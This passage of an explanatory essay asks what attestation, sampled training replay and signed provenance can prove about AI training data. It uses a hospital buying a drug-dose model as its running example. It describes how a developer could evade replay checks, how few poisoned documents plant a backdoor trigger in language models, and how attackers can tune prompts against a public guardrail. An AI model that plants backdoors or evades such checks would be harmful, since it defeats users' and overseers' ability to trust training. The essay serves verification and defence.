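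The order of these operations matters because the developer commits to the result of a step before it can find out whether the recorder will replay it. The chain of hashes prevents the developer from editing an earlier record.

The recorder also has to check the update rule, because a developer could hide training data inside the rule to avoid declaring it in any batch. Training Witnesses therefore compiles the rule into a self-contained program, measures its size and records its hash.

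Storing all the weights at every step would take far too much space. The recorder instead calculates a few weighted sums of the numbers in each row of a weight matrix, and hashes the results. Take a row with two weights, 3 and 5, and a single sum with the multipliers 0.6 and 0.8:

- original weights: 0.6 × 3 + 0.8 × 5 = 5.8
- first weight changed to 7: 0.6 × 7 + 0.8 × 5 = 8.2
- second weight also changed, to 2: 0.6 × 7 + 0.8 × 2 = 5.8

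Changing only one weight always changes this sum, but someone who changes both weights can hide the difference. More generally, if the recorder takes l sums per row, a hidden change must change at least l + 1 weights in that row. A verifier can also calculate the sketch of the finished model and look for it in the record.

A verifier can use the batch hashes to check whether the developer trained on a particular passage. Besides hashing the whole batch, the recorder hashes every run of L consecutive tokens (the pieces into which a model's text is cut), where L is a fixed length. The verifier hashes the passage in the same way and searches the record for the results. The presence or absence of a match indicates whether the developer trained on the passage. The hospital could use this to check that its own test questions were not in the training data, but the search finds only exact wording,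 so it would miss a paraphrase.

The record covers only the training done after the initial weights were set. The verifier needs access to those weights, and Liu and Sharma assume that the developer can't hide much undeclared information in them. This is a strong assumption for a fine-tuned model, because the model it starts from has already learned from an enormous amount of text.

The tests covered models from 100 million to 2 billion parameters. On the largest, with 1% of steps replayed, training took at most 1.19 times as long and used at most 1.11 times as much memory. This is much less overhead than a zero-knowledge proof adds. However, these runs used only two GPUs, and the overhead was low partly because the recorder could copy data while the GPUs were waiting for each other.

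### The chance of getting away with it

Suppose that the recorder replays each step with probability p and that a replay always exposes a false step. A developer who makes k false steps escapes only if the recorder replays none of them:

Chance of escaping = (1 − p)^k

With p = 0.01, this gives:

| False steps | Chance that all escape |
| --- | --- |
| 1 | 99% |
| 10 | 90% |
| 100 | 37% |
| 500 | 0.7% |

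Replay is therefore good at catching a developer who cheats throughout a long run but poor at catching a few false steps. In their experiments, Liu and Sharma spread undeclared data evenly over the run, and the system detected harmful amounts of it almost every time. A developer who put the same data into a few batches would be harder to catch.

This is a particular problem for short runs. With 64 pairs per batch, one pass over the drug-dose file takes only 157 steps. If the developer secretly replaced five of those batches, it would escape detection 95% of the time at p = 0.01, but only 3% of the time at p = 0.5. Repeating half the steps of so short a run takes little compute, so the hospital should ask for a much higher replay rate than 1%.

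The bound that Liu and Sharma prove is weaker than (1 − p)^k, because a replay doesn't always expose a false step. The recorder compares the sketch, the full optimizer state and one randomly chosen weight. Training on an undeclared batch would normally change the sketch and the optimizer state, so a replay would catch it. But a careful cheat could carry out the honest step, keep the honest optimizer state, and then add a change to the weights that the sketch can't detect. A replay would catch this only if the one weight it looked at happened to differ. For changes of this kind, the bound on the chance of escaping one step is:

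1 − p × G/N

Here N is the number of weights in the model and G is the smallest number of weights that a hidden change must alter. If G is 10% of N, the guaranteed chance of detection is 0.1% per false step, so the probability that 500 false steps all go undetected could be as high as 61%. If G is 100 weights out of a billion, the guaranteed chance of detection is practically zero.

This is a worst case, and the attack may be hard to carry out. Liu and Sharma tried to alter a finished 100-million-parameter model while keeping its sketch the same, and the sketch still detected the altered versions they report. That is encouraging, but the evidence covers only one attack on one small model. Comparing all the weights in each replay should bring the bound back to (1 − p)^k, but would make replays slower.

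A developer could also train repeatedly until a dishonest run escaped detection. Liu and Sharma estimate that this would take 100 full attempts on average at p = 0.01, but the simple formula gives fewer than three for a run with 100 false steps. The main protection is their rule that the verifier allows one attempt per nonce and rejects any run that the developer abandons. A hospital would need to know that someone had enforced this rule.

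### A program in the hands of the person it checks

The recorder runs on a machine that the developer controls. If the developer could extract the recorder's signing keys, it could write a perfect record of a training run that never happened. Liu and Sharma use white-box cryptography to disguise the recorder's code and hide the keys inside it. They call it an "engineering assumption" that the developer cannot forge the recorder's behaviour, extract its code, or modify the code without making the record invalid.

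The evidence for this assumption is thin. The software did not undergo a full professional security audit. Kimi K3, an AI coding agent given the software, tried for eight hours to produce a valid but false record and failed. A company with a valuable model to sell could have a team of specialists try for months.

Their mathematical argument relies on a secure cryptographic link between the recorder and the rest of the software, such as a zero-knowledge proof of the recorder's own work, which is stronger protection than disguising the code. The reported speeds, including the 1.19 figure, are for the version with disguised code, so they don't apply to a version with the stronger protection. Running the recorder in a TEE would also protect it, but the hospital would then be trusting the chip maker again.

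A third possibility is for someone other than the developer to do the replay. *A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification* describes a design in which network taps capture evidence of what the computers are doing. Checkers then repeat random samples of the work in a separate facility with no outside connection. The design still needs trusted equipment, but only a small amount, for tasks such as hashing and comparing results. Zero-knowledge proofs are the fallback, in case they mature enough to become the better choice.

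### The same claim on different assumptions

*Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (Allen, Anchuri and colleagues, 2026) groups TEEs and cryptographic proofs together because both can provide computational integrity, which is assurance that an output came from running a certain program on a certain input. Sampled replay offers a statistical version of the same assurance. In each case, the hospital learns that applying the declared update rule to the declared data and starting model produced the model it is buying.

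As with a quote, this does not detect the wrong doses. The hospital still needs the supplier to identify the dataset and someone independent to read the declared rule. Training Witnesses can keep that rule secret from the verifier, so the hospital may have to rely on another party's reading of it.

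## What does signed provenance prove about a dataset or model?

The supplier of the drug-dose file can give the hospital a signed provenance statement that identifies the file, without special hardware or a mathematical proof. The hospital can check who signed the statement, which file it concerns, and whether anyone has altered the statement since, but it can't check in the same way whether the statement is true.

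### A statement about the drug-dose file

SLSA recommends an attestation format from in-toto, an open-source framework for recording the steps that produce software. An attestation in this format has an envelope, which carries the signature, and a statement inside it. The statement has a subject, which identifies one or more files, and a predicate, which contains the claims about them.

Suppose that the supplier's staff typed the questions and answers into a table, and that a script on the supplier's build server exported the table as the file it sells. The statement might look like this:

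```
{
  "_type": "in-toto statement, version 1",
  "subject": [{
    "name": "drug-doses.jsonl",
    "digest": { "sha256": "7c1e..." }
  }],
  "predicateType": "SLSA provenance, version 1",
  "predicate": {
    "buildDefinition": {
      "buildType": "export of question-answer pairs",
      "externalParameters": { "pairs": 10000 },
      "resolvedDependencies": [
        { "name": "dose-table.csv", "digest": { "sha256": "19fa..." } },
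        { "name": "export.py", "digest": { "sha256": "e350..." } }
      ]
    },
    "runDetails": {
      "builder": { "id": "the supplier's build server" }
    }
  }
}
```

A real statement would give the hashes in full and use web addresses for the types and the builder's id.

Under in-toto's *Statement layer specification*, software matches a statement's subject to a file only by hash, so renaming the file doesn't affect the match. A subject can list hashes from several functions, and one matching hash is enough if both sides accept the function that produced it. The hospital should therefore refuse MD5, because a dishonest supplier could make two files with the same MD5 hash, show one to an expert and deliver the other.

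The subject contains a hash and not the file itself, so people can sign statements about files they have never opened.

### What the signature protects

Sigstore's *package dsse*, documentation from an open-source project for signing software, sets out exactly what the supplier signs. The signing program joins together a version label, the type of the message, the message, and the lengths of the last two. For the type "note" and the message "dose", it would sign this:

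`DSSEv1 4 note 4 dose`

The lengths fix where the type ends and the message begins. Signing the type as well as the message prevents an attacker from passing off the same characters as a different kind of document. In the supplier's envelope, the message is the whole statement, so changing the file's hash or any part of the predicate invalidates the signature. The envelope can also name the signer's key, but the signature doesn't cover that name. The hospital has to decide for itself whose signature it will accept.

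The signer chooses the contents of the predicate. SLSA advises inventing a new kind of predicate if none of the existing ones fits. The supplier could invent one called "dose accuracy", enter `"wrongDoses": 0` and sign it. The signature would pass every check, although 300 of the doses are wrong. The supplier could also leave the export script out of the provenance, or list a formulary that nobody consulted.

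A relying party can at least demand a complete set of statements. In a primer on the SLSA website, in-toto's maintainers describe a signed policy called a layout, which lists the steps of a process, the people or systems allowed to carry out each step, and rules for the files each step may use and produce. Verification software compares the statements with the layout. Besides provenance, the statements can record test results, a trace of what a program did while it ran, or a review by a person.

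If the developer's layout required an export on the supplier's server from a table with a particular hash, the software would detect a missing step or the wrong signer.

A verifier can sign a single summary of its findings, with its verdict and the hash of the policy it applied. The hospital then doesn't have to check every statement, but it relies on the verifier and still has to find out what the policy required.

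### Whose signature it is

With ordinary signatures, the supplier must keep a private key safe for years and get the matching public key to every customer. Sigstore's *Overview* describes how to avoid this by signing with an account instead of a long-lived key.

The supplier's software creates a new pair of keys and gets an identity token from a provider such as Google or GitHub. The token contains an email address or, for an automated process, details of the running workflow. Sigstore's certificate authority, Fulcio, checks the token and issues a certificate that ties the public key to that identity. The certificate is valid for 10 minutes, according to Sigstore's *Fulcio* page. The software signs the file or statement, discards the private key, and records the hash, signature and certificate in a public log called Rekor.

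Months later, the hospital can check the signature against the certificate, trace the certificate to Sigstore's root of trust, and use the log to confirm that the supplier signed during those 10 minutes. The hospital also has to compare the identity in the certificate with the one it expects. Anyone with an email account can obtain a valid certificate, so without this comparison the hospital would accept a stranger's signature.

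According to Sigstore's *Security model*, a log entry shows that a piece of data existed before a certain time. That is useful if two companies later disagree about which version they exchanged. The entry doesn't establish who created the data, since someone could copy another company's dataset and sign it first.

An attacker who takes over an account can get Fulcio certificates in its name. Those certificates have to appear in a public log, but Fulcio does not monitor the log for its users, so owners have to check it themselves to discover the misuse.

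### How hard the record is to forge

A record of origin is only as good as the system that writes it. SLSA grades such systems by build level, where a build is the process that turns source files into a finished product. For the drug-dose file, the build is the export. SLSA's *Build* page gives these levels:

| Level | Requirement | Protection |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | None | None |
| 1 | The build platform generates a provenance record, which may be unsigned | Mistakes, such as building from the wrong version |
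| 2 | A hosted platform generates and signs the record | Tampering after the build |
| 3 | The platform also prevents builds from influencing one another and keeps the signing secrets out of their reach | Tampering during the build |

SLSA describes a level 1 record as trivial to forge. At level 2, an outsider can't easily forge one, but someone who gets into the build may be able to. Level 3 is meant to prevent that too. If the supplier's server met level 3, the hospital would have good evidence that the listed script turned the listed table into the file.

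### The TanStack packages

The difference between levels 2 and 3 became important on 11 May 2026, when attackers published 84 malicious versions of 42 packages from TanStack, which makes popular open-source tools for web developers. NVD's *CVE-2026-45321 Detail*, the US government's record of the flaw, puts the publication between about 19:20 and 19:26 UTC. The malicious versions appeared under TanStack's legitimate identity on npm, the main public registry for JavaScript packages. The same campaign hit more than 170 packages, including some from Mistral AI.

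All 84 versions carried valid SLSA provenance. In its response to the incident, SLSA (2026) explains that the records correctly named the build service (GitHub's hosted machines), the source repository (TanStack/router) and the release workflow on the repository's main branch. The attackers had run their own code inside TanStack's release process, taken the identity token and used it to sign the packages. TanStack's postmortem, as summarized in traeai's *Postmortem*, reports that the attackers stole no npm tokens. Avoiding long-lived passwords did not prevent the attack, because a short-lived token was enough.

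The provenance records established only that something running in TanStack's release workflow had signed these packages. Many readers took valid provenance to mean also that the workflow had built the packages from TanStack's source code, as TanStack intended, and that they were therefore safe to install. *TanStack Npm Supply-Chain Attack*, by the security vendor CybelAngel, describes valid provenance as the proof that defenders rely on to confirm that nobody has tampered with a package. Even a package built correctly from the official source may be unsafe to install, since the source can contain malicious code too.

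According to SLSA, npm's built-in provenance reaches only build level 2, not level 3 as several reports said of the packages. Level 2 does not require builds to be isolated from one another. SLSA says a level 3 platform would have blocked the route the attackers took. It has an interest in defending its own standard, but the argument is convincing because level 3 explicitly forbids one build from planting false entries in a cache that another build uses, which is what the attackers did.

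SLSA also acknowledges that a customer who checked for the expected builder, repository and workflow would have accepted the malicious packages, and that an attacker who fully controls the code inside a trusted build can still produce a record that meets the standard. It adds that developers on GitHub can currently reach level 3 by using a shared workflow that they don't write themselves, so users have to trust whoever controls that workflow.

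Two other checks could have helped. Both workflow runs that published malicious packages ended in failure, so an alert for packages published by failed runs would have caught them within minutes. If the build was reproducible, meaning that it gives the same output every time, an independent party could also have built the packages from the same source on its own computers and compared them with the published ones.

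If the supplier of the drug-dose file shared its table and script, the developer could do this second check by running the export again and comparing hashes. A different hash might mean that an attacker had changed some answers during the supplier's export.

### Training claims and a gate

Provenance for a model has to cover more than a software build. Tan, Singer and Anagnostopoulos (2026), in *Attesting LLM Pipelines*, propose that developers record six kinds of training claim, sign them through Sigstore as in-toto predicates, and tie them to the hash of the model:

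| Claim | Contents |
| --- | --- |
| Data lineage | Names, versions or hashes of the datasets, and the sampling policy |
| Code lineage | Training scripts, configuration and code versions |
| Environment | Software dependencies, the hash of the system image and important library versions |
| Hyperparameters | Optimizer, learning-rate schedule, batch size and random seeds, in hashed form |
| Compute | Type of accelerator and driver versions, in hashed form |
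| Run metadata | Start and end times, a checksum of the logs and hashes of the outputs |

The hashed entries keep some of the developer's methods confidential. The hospital could confirm a learning-rate schedule that the developer disclosed, but couldn't read the schedule from the record.

Users can learn how to handle the finished model from a separate set of release claims. These claims cover its file format, any code packaged with it, malware scan results, a summary of basic tests, and the permissions it needs.

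A program that Tan and colleagues call a promotion gate examines these claims before a model or dataset enters a trusted system. It checks the format, verifies any available signatures and provenance, and scans the files for malicious code. It then allows, quarantines or blocks the file and records the reasons.

In one example, a team downloads a model from a public hub. The model has no signing identity, and its format allows code to run when someone loads it. The gate quarantines the model until someone repackages it in a safe format or supplies the missing evidence. The gate can also block the model if it tries to open an unexpected network connection when the team loads it in an isolated test environment.

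The drug-dose model would probably get through, since its claims could all be true and a scan would find no malicious code in it.

A backdoor is hidden behaviour that a rare trigger sets off, such as a model giving a dangerous answer whenever a certain phrase appears. Tan and colleagues acknowledge that static analysis, which inspects files without running the model, cannot fully detect subtle backdoors, and that such risks may need task-specific validation. A signature doesn't help if the developer unknowingly trained on poisoned data. The model would have a backdoor and a genuine record of the data that caused it, but nobody could tell from the record which examples were poisoned.

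The proposal is a four-page position paper with a plan for testing the gate but no results yet. One planned measure is the share of steps in an attack that trigger at least one of the gate's rules. A gate that quarantined everything would score perfectly on this measure, so the planned count of false alarms on harmless files is just as important.

The developer writes the data-lineage claim. The gate can confirm the signature and compare hashes, but it also cannot detect whether the developer named one dataset and trained on another.

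### Adding hardware to the record

Atlas (Spoczynski, Melara and Szyller, 2025), a prototype from Intel's research laboratory, narrows this gap by combining signed provenance with remote attestation. It runs a recording program next to the training software on the cloud company's machines. As with PAL\*M, the work runs inside a TEE, and the signed record of each stage contains hashes of its inputs and outputs.

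Each signed record also contains the hashes of the records for its inputs, so a verifier can trace a finished model back through training to the preparation of the data. The records use a format that C2PA originally designed for media files, and they go into an extended version of Sigstore's Rekor log.

The hardware evidence makes these records more reliable than a developer's word alone about which dataset it used. But if the supplier of the reference values had approved the drug-dose file with its errors, Atlas would flag any later correction as an unexpected change.

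Spoczynski and colleagues report that Atlas added less than 8% overhead to training in preliminary tests with small language models. They also had difficulty with support for attesting GPUs, which PAL\*M has since addressed for a single GPU. They argue that Atlas would reveal inputs that a producer failed to declare, but their evaluation doesn't include an attempt to hide any. They also assume that the operators of the log and the verifiers are honest.

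### Signing finished models

Companies already use a simpler form of signing for finished models. Red Hat's *Model authenticity and transparency with Sigstore* describes how the software hashes every file in a model and lists their paths and hashes in a manifest. The developer then signs the manifest, so one signature covers a model that may consist of dozens of files.

Google, NVIDIA and the security company HiddenLayer released the first stable version of a library for signing models in April 2025 (Google, 2025). A specification from the Open Source Security Foundation followed in June, and *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification* (Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues, 2025) describes it. NVIDIA says in *Bringing Verifiable Trust to AI Models* that it has signed all its own models in its NGC catalogue since March 2025. According to HiddenLayer, Google's model hub Kaggle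 is also adopting the specification.

Google says that users can verify that a model is "exactly the model that was created by the developers". The hospital would then not have to compare the model's hash by hand, and would be protected against a model that someone had swapped or altered on the way. Such a signature does not have to name the training data.

Signed records of training data are much less established than signed models. Atlas is a prototype, the promotion gate is a proposal, and many large developers don't disclose their data, signed or unsigned. In *Tracing the Data Trail*, Hohensinner, Mutlu and colleagues (2026) reviewed 95 publications and concluded that the life cycle of language models' training data "remains opaque". They note that major developers keep the origins of their data secret for commercial reasons.

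### Before the first signature

A chain of signed records may contain claims about events before the first signature, but there is no earlier signed record to check them against.

Photography should be the easiest case, because a camera can sign a picture at the moment of capture. Canon (2026) announced such a system for news organisations in May 2026, based on the C2PA standard. The system is meant to help preserve provenance "from the point of capture onward", and starts with two camera models in Europe, the Middle East and Africa.

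Signing can fail even there, as it did on Nikon's Z6 III camera. Nikon added C2PA signatures to the camera in August 2025, in a service still in beta, and within about a week the photographer Adam Horshack had found a way around them. PetaPixel's *Nikon Z6 III’s C2PA Functionality Has a Significant Security Vulnerability* (2025) reported that a user could combine several images, including one from a camera without C2PA enabled, and the Z6 III would sign the result. heise's *Nikon struggles with security problems in photo authentication* identifies the camera's multiple-exposure function as the cause.

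Nikon confirmed the problem on 4 September and suspended the service, according to an email to users quoted in PetaPixel's *Nikon Can’t Fully Solve the Z6 III’s C2PA Problems Alone* (2025). Digital Camera World's *Nikon revokes all C2PA image authenticity certificates after major vulnerability exposed* reported that the company also said it would revoke every C2PA certificate it had issued. Revoking the certificates lets people know to stop relying on them, but it can't show which of the signed pictures were genuine. Even a camera without this flaw would sign a photograph of a staged scene or another photograph.

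Training text usually has a much longer history before anyone signs it. FineWeb, a public dataset, contains up to 15 trillion tokens of text from the web, and few web pages carry a signature from the person who wrote them. A company could sign all of FineWeb today to record exactly which text it contains, but the signature would not be evidence of where each page's author got the facts.

The provenance of the drug-dose file begins with the export of an existing table. An employee may have typed 5 mg instead of 0.5 mg a month earlier. The supplier may have bought the table from another company, or had a language model write the answers. The provenance statement could still be accurate in every field, because it lists the table as an input but does not record how the table was made.

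The supplier could start the chain earlier by signing a record each time an employee saved an answer. A pharmacist or someone else would still have to notice a wrong dose, but the supplier could then trace it to the account that entered it and look for other mistakes from the same account. If the training claims were also signed, the hospital could find out whether its model was trained on the faulty file.

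## Can any attestation show that training data is correct?

For most training data, no attestation can show correctness. The hospital could hold a valid quote from the training run, a zero-knowledge proof of every update and a signed provenance record for the file, and all 300 wrong doses could still be in the file. Attestation can show that data is correct only when a program can determine this from the data itself or from how the training ran, which is possible for a formal mathematical proof but not for a drug dose.

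### The same quote in two worlds

A quote or a proof supports a statement of the form "program f, run on data with hash h, produced model M". Suppose one pair in the supplier's file recommends 5 mg of a drug for a certain patient. Two possible worlds could differ only in how the drug works, so that the right dose is 5 mg in one and 0.5 mg in the other.

The file contains the same bytes in both worlds, so its hash is the same. The program does the same arithmetic and produces the same model, and the processor signs the same measurements. A verifier who looks only at the quote must therefore reach the same verdict on the dose in both worlds, and that verdict is wrong in one of them.

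A correct pair can also become wrong while its hash stays the same, for example when the publisher of a formulary lowers the recommended dose that the pair gives.

Fernández-Barrios, Pastor-López and colleagues (2026), in *Observational Indistinguishability and Integrity Blind Regions in Hybrid Quantum-Classical Workflows*, give a formal version. They study systems that combine quantum and ordinary computers, but this part of their reasoning applies to any check. Let s be the complete state of affairs, V(s) the part that a checker can see, and S the check, whose result depends only on what the checker sees. Then:

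If V(s₁) = V(s₂), then S(V(s₁)) = S(V(s₂))

The proof is that a function gives the same output for the same input. If the checker sees the same thing in both cases, a more sophisticated check, a longer hash or a stronger signature can't help, because the checker needs more information to tell the cases apart.

Their main example is a service that detects network intrusions. Its operators measure its accuracy by comparing its predictions with a file of verdicts from human analysts. If the file is out of date, or its lines no longer match the predictions, the measured accuracy changes even though the model hasn't. A valid signature on the file doesn't reveal either problem. When Fernández-Barrios and colleagues altered the verdicts in 3,600 trials, checks that looked only at the inputs and predictions gave the same results as before, which follows from the formula.

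The extra information has to come from outside. They also prove that if one party controls both the labels and the reference used to check them, a local verifier can't distinguish the original pair from a consistent replacement. For example, the supplier of the drug-dose file could produce an answer key from the same faulty table, and the file would match it perfectly.

The reference also has to be detailed enough to catch errors in individual answers. If someone swaps the doses in two of the supplier's answers, each dose still appears in the file as often as before. A check on the distribution of doses would therefore pass, even if it ran inside a TEE and came with a valid attestation quote. Only a trusted reference that gives the right dose for each question would expose the swap.

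Several designers of attestation systems acknowledge this limit. Akgül and colleagues, who designed proofs of fine-tuning, write that verification of training is "hollow without credible claims about the data". *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (2026) proposes remote attestation to show that a funding body used the approved AI model and scoring rubric. It warns that a poorly trained model would still produce "attestable but poor evaluations", and that attestation would not fix a flawed rubric.

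The system in *Attestream* (Oda, 2026) has the same limit. A company that sells a stream of data, such as daily sensor readings, wants to know whether its customers are using it. Each customer has to register the hash of a model trained on the latest delivery within an agreed time, such as one day, or a program on a blockchain suspends further deliveries. The program can confirm that the customer registered a hash, but "not that the hash denotes a genuine model". A customer could register the hash of a random file instead for about 4 cents, at the prices Oda assumes for a cheap blockchain network. Oda therefore calls the system an incentive and not a proof of training. A customer who cheats has at least signed a false report, and the seller can include a right to spot checks in the contract.

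### Harmful data with accurate records

Wrong doses are an accident, but an attacker can also plant harmful data. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (2025), Souly, Rando and colleagues tested how much an attacker would need. The work came mainly from the UK AI Security Institute, the AI developer Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute, a British research centre.

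The researchers trained 72 language models from scratch, with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion or 13 billion parameters. They trained half of the models on about 20 tokens of text per parameter, a common rule for using computing power efficiently, and the rest on half or twice that amount. They scattered 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents through the text. Each contained ordinary text, then a trigger phrase, then gibberish. The aim was to create a backdoor that would make the model write gibberish whenever the phrase appeared in a prompt.

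The researchers measured success by comparing the perplexity of the models' output with and without the trigger. A rise of 50 already meant noticeably damaged text. With 250 or 500 poisoned documents, the rise exceeded 200 by the end of training at every model size, but with 100 the attack failed. The models wrote normally without the trigger, so someone testing them on ordinary prompts would not have noticed the attack.

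Earlier research assumed that an attacker must control a fixed percentage of the training data, which would make large models harder to poison. In these experiments, whether an attack worked depended on the number of poisoned documents, not their percentage of the training data. For the largest model, 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the training tokens. If the clean documents were about as long as the poisoned ones, a reviewer reading documents at random would have to read about 1.9 million to have a 95% chance of coming across a poisoned one.

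Anthropic cautions that the pattern may not hold for larger models or for more harmful behaviour, since writing gibberish is a simple and fairly harmless backdoor. Souly and colleagues partly address the doubt about harmful behaviour by fine-tuning Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct so that a trigger made it comply with harmful requests it would otherwise refuse. Again, success depended mainly on the number of poisoned examples, not their share of the dataset. The developer of the drug-dose model is also fine-tuning, and someone could easily hide a few hundred poisoned examples in a small file from an outside supplier.

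Accurate records don't prevent such attacks if the poisoned documents were in the dataset before anyone hashed it. Hashes help only if the attacker changes the dataset after someone trustworthy has inspected and approved it.

Screening the data before training is a more direct but imperfect defence. Balcells Obeso, Qi and colleagues (2026) found in *Automated Subtle Emergent Misalignment Research* that training data can pass a safety screen and still make a small research model misaligned, meaning it behaves in harmful ways its developers did not intend.

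False statements can cause this too. *Knowingly Wrong* (2026) found that a model trained on false facts became more misaligned the more it still believed the true fact afterwards. The same false fact caused less misalignment when the training data described a world in which it was true. The screening methods tested in the paper did not show how much a dataset would misalign the model, although standard tests of the finished model could still detect the misalignment. The drug-dose file is a milder case, since 9,700 of its answers are right and nobody wrote it to teach a falsehood. Still, the hospital shouldn't assume that the only effect of a wrong answer is that the model repeats it.

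### Origin as evidence

The two worlds show that a quote can't prove that a dose is right. The hospital may still learn something from knowing where the dose came from, because one world may be much more likely than the other.

Suppose that an answer came from one of two suppliers, and that either is equally likely. Answers from supplier A are right 98% of the time and answers from supplier B are right 80% of the time. The hospital's confidence in the answer should be:

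- before it knows the supplier: 0.5 × 98% + 0.5 × 80% = 89%
- after it learns that the supplier was A: 98%
- after it learns that the supplier was B: 80%

A signed provenance record can name the supplier, which can raise the hospital's confidence from 89% to 98%. Even if there were a 5% chance that a record naming A was false and the answer came from B, the hospital's confidence would still be about 97%. But if both suppliers were right 90% of the time, even an unforgeable record would not change the hospital's confidence.

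Proof of origin matters most when anyone could otherwise have made the data up. Allen and colleagues describe a patient who uploads a copy of her health record to a company that is training a diagnostic model. The company can't tell whether she altered or invented it. A cryptographic service called an oracle could relay the record from the hospital's web portal and prove that it came from there. This rules out forgery by the patient, which may be the largest risk, but a doctor's misdiagnosis in the record would come through unchanged.

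Someone had to establish the 98% figure by comparing a sample of supplier A's earlier answers with a reliable formulary and counting the mistakes. If they found 20 errors in 1,000 answers, the true rate of correct answers is probably between 97% and 99%. The signature does not establish this track record, but it lets the hospital apply it to a new file.

A supplier's track record may also be a poor guide to its later data. Supplier A might replace its pharmacists with a language model and keep signing with the same key. The malicious TanStack packages carried valid provenance from a respected project, so a customer who relied on the project's history would have installed them.

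An average can also mislead. If one question in ten is about a child, a supplier could be right on 99.5% of questions about adults and 84.5% of questions about children and still average 98%. A children's hospital would need to know the figure for children.

### Checks that a machine can settle

A more direct approach is to have a program check the data inside a TEE and put the result in the quote. In *Machine Learning Property Attestations using TEEs*, Duddu, Järvinen and colleagues (2024) give the general form of such a claim as "model M, trained on dataset D, has accuracy p on test set T". They tried this on a small image classifier. Measuring its accuracy took about 3.5 seconds and producing the attestation took another 6 milliseconds, so attesting a check adds very little time once the enclave has started.

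Whether the result settles correctness depends on what information the program needs. The two-worlds argument doesn't apply to a property that depends only on the file's bytes, because the same bytes can't have the property in one world and lack it in the other. *Proof-Gated Publication* (2026) describes such a check, which guarantees that a published dataset is exactly the one its producer declared. A program could establish that the drug-dose file has 10,000 pairs and that every answer contains a number and a unit. It could also find two pairs that give different doses for the same question. If that question has only one right answer, at least one of the doses must be wrong. Checking the bytes alone can therefore expose some errors, but it can't show that the remaining answers are right.

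Attestation can show much more in formal mathematics. Lean is a computer language in which people and AI models write theorems and proofs, and a small program called the kernel checks every step. Suppose a dataset consists of 10,000 theorems with their proofs. A program could run the kernel on each proof and attest that all of them passed. If the kernel has no bugs, every proof correctly proves its stated theorem. Anyone with a copy of the dataset could repeat the check, so the TEE is mainly useful when the supplier wants to keep the data secret.

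The program would also have to reject proofs that rely on extra axioms, since a Lean file can declare a false statement as an axiom. A person still has to judge whether the formal theorem means what readers will take it to mean. In Lean, subtraction on the natural numbers stops at zero, so "2 − 3 = 0" is a theorem. A model that took this as ordinary arithmetic would learn something false, even though the proof is correct.

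The drug-dose file can come close to this standard. Suppose a publisher releases its formulary as a table, and every question in the file gives the drug and the patient's age and weight in fixed fields. A program could look up each dose and attest that file D agrees with formulary F in all 10,000 pairs, which is a fact about the bytes of two files. The 300 wrong doses would fail this check. The hospital would then rely on the publisher of F to have the doses right. But if the questions are in ordinary prose, the program has to interpret them before looking up the doses, and it may misread some.

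### Checks on the process

Some properties belong to the way a model was trained. Differential privacy is one. It limits how much any single record can affect the finished model, so that an outsider can learn little about the person behind the record. In the usual definition, D and D′ are two datasets that differ by one record, and for any set of possible models S:

Pr[training on D gives a model in S] ≤ e^ε × Pr[training on D′ gives a model in S] + δ

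A small ε means strong privacy. With ε = 2, adding or removing one person's record can make a result at most about 7.4 times as likely, apart from the small allowance δ.

To achieve this, the training program limits the size of each example's contribution to an update and then adds random noise. The noise makes the model worse, so a developer has a motive to leave it out and claim to have added it. An auditor can't tell from the finished weights whether noise was added, since the same weights could in principle come from a run with or without it. The auditor therefore needs evidence about the run.

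*Towards TEE-Certified DP* (Ge, Qu and colleagues, 2026) proposes a way to certify differentially private training on older GPUs that have no TEE. The GPUs calculate the contributions. A TEE on the main processor keeps the official copy of the model, adds the noise and repeats a random selection of the GPUs' calculations. This took 4.4 to 14.9% longer than ordinary differentially private training on language-model tasks. Running everything inside the processor's TEE took 8.0 to 9.2 times as long.

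As with Training Witnesses, random checks catch frequent cheating better than occasional cheating. A TEE that repeated 6% of the training steps would have about a 95% chance of catching a developer who made 50 blatantly false steps. Ge and colleagues accept that fewer than 50 may go undetected, but argue that a developer would gain little from them. In their tests, 50 false steps improved the model's score by less than one point on five of six tasks and by about 2.3 points on the sixth.

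A subtler problem is that rounding gives a GPU and an ordinary processor slightly different results for the same calculation. The TEE has to tolerate these small differences, so a dishonest developer could hide a small change in every step. The TEE therefore adds up the differences it finds and stops the run when the total gets too large.

The argument about motives is persuasive for a company that wants a more accurate model, but weaker if someone wants to expose a particular patient. Ge and colleagues calculate that in the worst case, a few false steps aimed at one person could multiply ε by a factor in the hundreds, leaving that person with practically no protection. Their attestation has a known gap but is still good evidence that the developer followed the privacy procedure. It doesn't show whether the data was accurate. Differential privacy would limit the effect of any one dose on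 the model equally, whether the dose was right or wrong.

### Checkers that make mistakes

For most data, a program can only estimate whether the content is right or safe. Jin, Duan and colleagues (2026), in *Proof-of-Guardrail in AI Agents and What (Not) to Trust from It*, show what happens when someone attests such an estimate. A guardrail is a program that checks an AI system's inputs and outputs and blocks any it classifies as harmful or false. Users of an online AI agent can't see whether the developer runs the advertised guardrail.

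In their system, the guardrail and the agent run together in a TEE on Amazon's cloud. The agent stays secret, but the guardrail's code is public, so anyone can calculate its expected measurement. Each response can come with a quote that contains the guardrail's measurement and a hash of the response. The researchers simulated cheating by changing the guardrail's code, the quote or the response, and verification correctly failed every time.

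The guardrails themselves did much worse. Llama Guard 3, which looks for unsafe content, caught only 54% of the unsafe examples, and 59% of the examples it flagged were unsafe. Loki, which checks facts by searching the web, caught 81% of the false claims but also wrongly flagged 39% of the true ones.

If a checker with Loki's error rates went through the drug-dose file, the result would be roughly this:

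| Answers in the file | Flagged as false | Not flagged |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 300 wrong | 243 | 57 |
| 9,700 right | 3,783 | 5,917 |

If the supplier deleted everything the checker flagged, the share of wrong answers would fall from 3% to about 1%, but the supplier would lose 40% of its file. The remaining dataset would still contain 57 wrong doses, along with a valid attestation that it had passed a fact check. The checker's error rates come from general-knowledge questions, and a newer checker or one designed for medicine would probably do better. Attesting the check would not change its error rate.

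Jin and colleagues describe two further weaknesses. The guardrail has to be public for users to verify it, so a dishonest developer can test against it repeatedly until harmful responses get through. And in their experiments, the program in the TEE called outside services for all the language-model work. The quote shows which services the program was written to call, but users have to trust those services to have run the right model. Jin and colleagues conclude that nobody should advertise the system as "proof-of-safety".

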